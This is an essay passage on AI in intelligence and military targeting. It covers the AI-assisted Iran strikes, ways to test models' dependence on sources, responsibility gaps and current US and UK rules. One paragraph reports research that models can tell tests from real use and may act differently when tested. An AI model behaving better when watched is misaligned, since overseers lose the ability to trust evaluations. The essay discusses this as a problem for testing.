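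People also need time to check, and in the Iran war they had little. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. They relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that merges intelligence from many sources and recommends targets, with Anthropic's Claude as an additional reasoning layer. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI had reduced work that used to take hours or days to seconds. Over the 38 days, the forces struck a new target about every four minutes on average. Reviewing each target could take longer than that, because many people worked in parallel and must have prepared some targets before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed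 by AI*, that operators had an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence.

On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that American officials have confirmed US involvement to several news organisations, and that reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI contributed. Outdated information in a target file can cause such a strike even without AI. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. If so, someone had already recorded the crucial fact and the people choosing targets did not use it, as happened with the doubts about Curveball.

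Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's original Maven project, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017. That shortage makes verification harder, because a command cannot check thousands of targets without trained staff. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", whether a person or a machine gave it. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody had questioned, and AI could help people make such errors faster.

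### What an agency can test in a model but not in an agent

Only the CIA or a foreign service could question a secret agent, and a nervous or hung-over agent might not tolerate many questions. An official can question a model for as long as necessary, and can give it the same evidence a hundred times to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. The most useful test is to change the evidence and see whether the conclusion changes. An INR analyst described after the war what the biological weapons case would have looked like without Curveball, and an agency using a model can run that kind of test before a war starts.

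Outsiders can find out by experiment what affects a model's conclusions, even though its stated reasons may be unreliable. Suppose analysts give a model the whole Iraq file 100 times, and it concludes in 90 runs that Iraq is making biological weapons. If they then remove everything that came from Curveball and it reaches that conclusion in only 20 of 100 runs, they know that the judgment depends heavily on one source. Researchers measure the effect of a planted hint in the same way.

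Analysts can remove a source only if they know which papers relied on him, and in 2002 many did not. They also cannot remove what a model learned in training. Texts written after 2003 report that Iraq did not have the suspected weapons, so using the Iraq file to test a model trained on those texts would show little about how it would have done at the time. Tests on most other famous intelligence failures would have the same problem, because people have written so much about them.

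Tests on future events avoid this. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests models and people on events that have not happened yet. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, and a group of people with outstanding forecasting records had 0.081 (lower is better). The institute expected models to catch up within about a year. Mandel and Barnes needed years of one unit's reports to collect about 1,500 scorable forecasts. A model can make that many in a day, though researchers must still wait for the events before they can score the forecasts. Leaders could therefore have more scored forecasts from a model than from any analyst who briefs them.

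A model may behave differently in tests than in use. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish tests from real conversations much better than chance, though not quite as well as people. Human agents also behave well when they know their handlers are checking them, but testers can repeat a disguised check on a model a thousand times, which handlers have seldom been able to do with an agent.

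Some intelligence officers think the agencies have more to fear from moving slowly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, the third of the September articles, the former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier warns that without radical change the agencies could become obsolete before they notice, and proposes new investment and policy changes to prevent this. The warning is plausible, because officials who can get an answer from a chatbot in seconds may stop waiting for their analysts. If they do, they will be using AI analysis without anyone trained to test it.

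### Why no program can check a judgment about intentions

By October 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. That month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In June, Pfaff had written in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) that AI cannot think, adding that a language model, when prompted, will generate text saying that it cannot produce new knowledge. But a model's account of itself proves little, as the hint experiments show.

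OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks each step of an argument against fixed rules. This check lets people trust a proof without trusting the model that wrote it or understanding how the model found it. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the conjecture, but they only need to read a small part of the Lean version to do so.

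Pfaff is more convincing about what analysts do, which includes weighing rival interpretations, assessing confidence and bringing out dissent. No program can check this work as Lean checks a mathematical proof, because analysts start from reports that may be false rather than from agreed axioms. Even when the reports are true, a conclusion seldom follows from them by logic alone. An Iraqi order for mobile fermenters, for example, would fit both a weapons programme and a plan to make animal feed.

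Some intelligence claims can be checked against outside evidence. A boarding party or a port inspector can open a container, and the IAEA was able to compare the Niger documents with genuine letters. In such cases a model's opaque reasoning matters less, provided someone checks the claim before acting and uses a less dangerous method than boarding a Chinese ship by force.

A foreign leader's intentions are harder to check because there may be nothing to inspect. He may not have decided yet, or he may change his mind when he learns what his enemies expect. If a model predicts an attack and the government issues a warning, but no attack follows, the warning may have worked or the model may have been wrong. Even the invasion of Iraq did not test the American agencies' judgments about when Saddam would use chemical or biological weapons, because he had none to use.

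## Who answers for decisions that rest on AI analysis

When nobody can check an AI system's judgment in advance, an official still has to decide whether to act on it. Philosophers and governments disagree about who should answer for the decision if it goes wrong.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system estimates an 80% chance that a warehouse abroad holds nerve agent for a planned attack. An analyst adopts the assessment, the agency passes it on, and the defence minister orders an air strike. The warehouse turns out to hold pesticide, and the strike kills nine workers. A year later, the same system estimates an 80% chance of an attack on one of her country's barracks abroad. This time she distrusts it and leaves the soldiers where they are. The attack happens and kills 20 of them.

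### Full responsibility or reasonable care

On the strictest view, the minister answers in full for both decisions. By tradition, British ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do, whoever made the mistake. This rule is easy to apply, and it stops a minister from escaping responsibility by blaming a machine. It is harsh if answering always means punishment, because a claim correctly rated 80% likely still turns out false one time in five. A minister who acts on ten unrelated claims like this has about an 89% chance of being wrong at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If any mistake could end her career, she will try to avoid making decisions.

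One way around this problem is to use Bovens's definition of accountability, which separates the duty to explain from the consequences. The minister can owe Parliament a full explanation of both decisions even if only one of them deserves a penalty.

A more lenient view is that she deserves blame only if she failed to take reasonable care. For the strike, that depends on what she asked. She could have asked how the system had performed on similar sites, what other evidence there was, and whether someone could watch the warehouse first. If she asked and got good answers, she was unlucky and doesn't deserve blame.

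Her refusal to move the soldiers is harder to defend. If she thinks an attack on a full barracks would be 100 times as bad as moving the soldiers for nothing, then moving them is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. To justify leaving them there, she would have to think the system's warning was almost worthless. One earlier mistake does not show that, because a system that is right 80% of the time will make such mistakes.

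The weakness of this view is that somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable. If "reasonable" means what ministers normally do, most of Blair's Cabinet met the standard in 2003, because hardly any of them asked difficult questions.

Responsibility can also be shared with the people who supplied the assessment. Suppose the company had updated its model a month before the strike, and the new version was worse at identifying chemicals. The company should have told the agency, the agency should have tested the new version, and the analyst should have mentioned that it was new. Each would answer for a particular failure, which avoids the problem of many hands. None of these failures would excuse the minister for asking too little. She cannot share responsibility for the barracks decision, because everyone below her did the job properly and she overruled them.

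### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for harm a machine causes. He began with the common idea that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that societies must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm the machines cause.

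The strike could be such a case if the company, the agency, the analyst and the minister were all careful, and the error came from a quirk in the training data that no reasonable test would have found. Nobody would then deserve blame for the nine deaths. But the same could happen with a human agent who lied after ten years of telling the truth. Matthias was also thinking mainly of machines that act by themselves, whereas a minister who reads an assessment still chooses whether to act on it. By Thompson's standard, she should allow for errors she cannot predict, for example by choosing a response that would do less damage if the assessment were wrong.

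Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci replied in 2021 that there are four gaps. People may be unable to find anyone to blame, to get an explanation from those involved, or to make officials explain themselves in public, and the people who build and use a system may feel no duty to prevent harm. Governments can address the last three even when nobody is to blame. Maximilian Kiener argued in 2022 that a person can also close part of the gap by volunteering to answer for harm they did not culpably cause.

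John Danaher, another philosopher, thinks some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and he argues that leaving a few of them to machines could spare people a heavy moral burden. This is a poor argument for using AI to choose military targets, because that burden is one reason leaders hesitate before they kill people.

### Blaming the nearest person

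The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries that people will blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the operator of an automated system often absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the system and its designers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Many early accounts blamed the operators for misreading the situation.

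In the minister's case, the nearest operator is the analyst who adopted the assessment. She might have had ten minutes to review it and no access to the test results. The Iraq case did not follow Elish's pattern, since the Army analysts who were wrong about the aluminium tubes received awards. But many people, most of them anonymous, had worked on those assessments. An AI system that records who approved each output would make it much easier to find a scapegoat.

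### Blame for doing nothing

On 22 July 2004, 13 days after the Senate committee criticised the agencies for reporting weapons that did not exist, the 9/11 Commission criticised the government for doing too little about al-Qaeda. On 6 August 2001 the CIA had given Bush a brief titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The commission found no sign that he and his top advisers discussed a possible attack in the United States again before 11 September. The brief gave no date or target, and Bush told the commission that it was historical.

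The commission also examined occasions when President Clinton's officials decided not to fire missiles at Osama bin Laden. In December 1998 they held back because they doubted the intelligence and feared killing civilians. Bin Laden left his room unexpectedly that night, so the missiles would have missed him. In May 1999 informants tracked him around Kandahar for five days and nights, and officials again held back. The commissioners found this decision harder to understand, but they pointed out that faulty intelligence had just led American forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The officials, like the imaginary minister, were deciding soon after a wrong assessment had caused harm.

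A leader can therefore expect criticism for acting on weak intelligence and for ignoring it. The blame for ignoring it is stronger, because the families of soldiers killed in a barracks can vote against the minister, while the families of workers killed in a foreign warehouse cannot. This imbalance probably pushes leaders towards using force. It also means that an inquiry should judge a refusal to strike as it would judge a strike, by what the leader knew and which options she had at the time.

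### The rules in force in late 2026

Under ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the general AI directive for American intelligence agencies, staff remain "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" they derive from AI, so they cannot officially blame the software. Accountability for outcomes is a strict standard, and Elish's warning applies if managers use it against junior analysts. The directive also requires agencies to audit their AI systems, keep a central register of models, let staff reject a system's findings, and tell readers when AI has produced or substantially influenced what they are reading.

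The directive has large exceptions. An agency can leave out the label for operational or security reasons, or to protect a source. It can waive the minimum risk-management practices if it reports the waiver within three days. Most of the directive does not apply to free public tools that an agency uses on the same terms as everyone else, so an analyst could take an answer from a free chatbot without breaking the labelling rule. The chatbot behind the report on the Chinese ship may have been one of these tools.

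Congress has separately required testing standards for the agencies' AI models, in a law reproduced on Congress.wiki. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the same law also requires documenting audits and tracking connected systems when a model changes.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It cancelled the Biden memorandum that ODNI had taken its minimum risk practices from, and gave officials 90 days to write a new policy. ODNI's authority to issue the directive comes from statutes and an older executive order, so the cancellation weakened the risk rules more than the rules on responsibility and labelling.

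Trump made commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. A commander who acted on a wrong assessment would not have breached these obligations if the assessment was unbiased and lawful. Trump also required AI systems to be reliable, but did not name anyone who must answer if they are not. Outsiders cannot read the part of the policy that belongs in a classified annex. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

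For weapons, the Pentagon uses a standard closer to reasonable care. According to its summary of the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and those who authorise a weapon must act "with appropriate care". The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not an AI assessment that persuades a person to fire an ordinary missile.

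Trump ordered a revision of the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied personnel. The Pentagon's revised principles for choosing targets would let AI initiate an action while people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Insurance Journal (2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June.

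British ministers have taken a similar line, saying in the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* that accountability for military effects "can never be delegated to a machine". The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires "meaningful human control", but officials describe it as an "aiming point". A team that cannot yet comply is expected to understand the risk and plan how it will comply. According to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*, every major organisation in the ministry now has a senior officer for responsible AI.

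That directive applies to Defence Intelligence, which is part of the ministry, but not to SIS, GCHQ or the JIC's drafters. Privacy International's *Artifical Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, found that British intelligence agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. The group had to infer much of how the agencies use AI from limited public information and from practice abroad. The safeguards it examined protect people's rights, so an agency could respect all of them and still give the prime minister a bad assessment.

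### The argument for moving fast

In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) argued on 30 June that the CIA cannot wait for a risk-free way to adopt AI, because none exists. He said buying a new technology and checking its security had often taken three years or more, by which time the technology was out of date. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months. He promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", but said only people can decide which path to follow.

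Ratcliffe is convincing about purchasing, but his promise to correct course works best for errors that show up quickly and do little damage. Users will notice a poor translation tool within days, but a false belief about hidden weapons can last until after an invasion, which no agency can undo.

In September, Tony Blair also called for AI to be at the heart of intelligence operations and warned that politicians who fail to adapt face a "profound and compounding disadvantage" (Harding, 2026, *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*). In 2003, he had also warned of the harm of waiting. Delay can be harmful in both cases, but that does not make a particular assessment or AI system reliable.

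Some critics of the American programme also want fast adoption. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) say the Pentagon was right to remove old barriers but has not built enough capacity to test what it buys. Its January strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. In May it raised the number of companies cleared to supply models to its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in testing staff. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions, though it dates from 2025.

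Kane and Chaudhry also complain that Trump's memorandum named no office to make sure AI is reliable and provided no money for the work. This is slightly unfair, because Trump told the defence secretary, the DNI and the head of the National Security Agency to produce testing methods and a joint strategy within 120 days. But the three share the job, and he gave them no new funds.

Other critics doubt that a human signature is much of a safeguard. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not amount to control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, agrees with Trump's emphasis on the chain of command, but he writes in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that such a system works only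 if the people enforcing it respect checks on their own power. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to put the main safeguards into law.

### Ministers after two automation scandals

Two welfare scandals show what can happen to ministers when an automated system harms people. The Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using an algorithm to choose whom to check. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that ministers, officials, Parliament and the courts had all failed the parents. Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. An election was already due two months later. Rutte's party won it, and he led the next government too.

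Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight. If that person had correctly claimed benefits while out of work, the government could demand some of the money back. Officials raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

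A royal commission with power to compel witnesses reported in July 2023, less than a year after it began. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet in 2015, had allowed his colleagues to be misled. His department had first advised that the scheme needed a change in the law. The Cabinet papers said it did not, and he never asked why the advice had changed. British ministers had failed to ask the same question about Lord Goldsmith's legal advice in 2003. Morrison rejected the finding and said he had relied on his department. By then he had been prime minister and lost an election, and he chose to leave Parliament in 2024.

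The Dutch ministers lost office together, but most did not have to answer for a particular mistake, and their leader soon returned to office. The Australian commission identified one minister's mistake precisely, but too late for him to lose his job over it. Neither outcome gives ministers much reason to examine an automated system before relying on it.

### Duties that could be written into law

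The mistakes over Iraq suggest some more specific duties. One is that a named official should adopt every AI assessment that goes to a minister, and answer for it as if he or she had written it. This would put Kiener's idea into practice. To avoid becoming the scapegoat that Elish describes, the official would need enough seniority to refuse, and access to the evidence and the test results. Some good assessments would be delayed while they waited for a signature. The obvious way to evade the duty is to sign without reading. An official who approves 300 assessments in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, so a law would need to limit the number or let auditors publish it. The signature should also cover any public version, including a foreword like Blair's.

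Agencies should also preserve the prompts, the model version, the sources and every answer, including answers they did not use. Nobody kept a comparable record of how officials drafted the September dossier. Storage is cheap, but the archive would be extremely valuable to a foreign spy, and suppliers would have to keep old models available so that an inquiry could rerun them. Officials could avoid the duty by using a private chatbot, or by asking repeatedly and keeping only the answer they liked. If a model supports a claim in only 20% of attempts, an official who asks five times has about a 67% chance of getting at least one answer that supports it. The system should therefore save everything automatically, and officials who use another system should have to declare it.

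Leaders could have a duty to repeat an assessment's main caveats whenever they cite it in public. Britain's Ministerial Code already expects ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament to offer their resignation, but does not cover those who sincerely overstate the evidence. A full caveat might reveal a source or show an enemy what the government does not know, but a leader could usually still give the probability and the level of confidence. Leaders would probably try to evade the duty by giving a vague warning, like the one in the September dossier. To prevent this, the JIC's chairman or the DNI could have the right to publish a correction. In the United States, where Congress would struggle to police a president's speeches, the DNI could instead have to notify the intelligence committees in writing within a week of the president going beyond an assessment.

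The last duty is to record a serious challenge before using force. Someone outside the team that produced the assessment would see the sources, argue that the assessment is wrong and propose a way to test it. The leader would then reply in writing. This procedure would have suited the March 2003 decision to invade Iraq, when nobody had formally reassessed the intelligence. It would be impossible for each target in a campaign as fast as the one in Iran, so the challenge there would have to cover the method for choosing targets and a random sample of the results. A leader facing an immediate attack could act first and record the challenge within two days.

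A government could evade this duty by choosing a compliant challenger or by holding the challenge after it had already decided. Both would be harder if the legislature's intelligence committee chose the challenger and the challenge had to take place before troops deployed. The duty should also apply when a leader rejects a warning that a named official has formally raised. Under that rule, the minister who left her soldiers in the barracks would have had to write down why, and someone might have asked her how much it would cost to move them.
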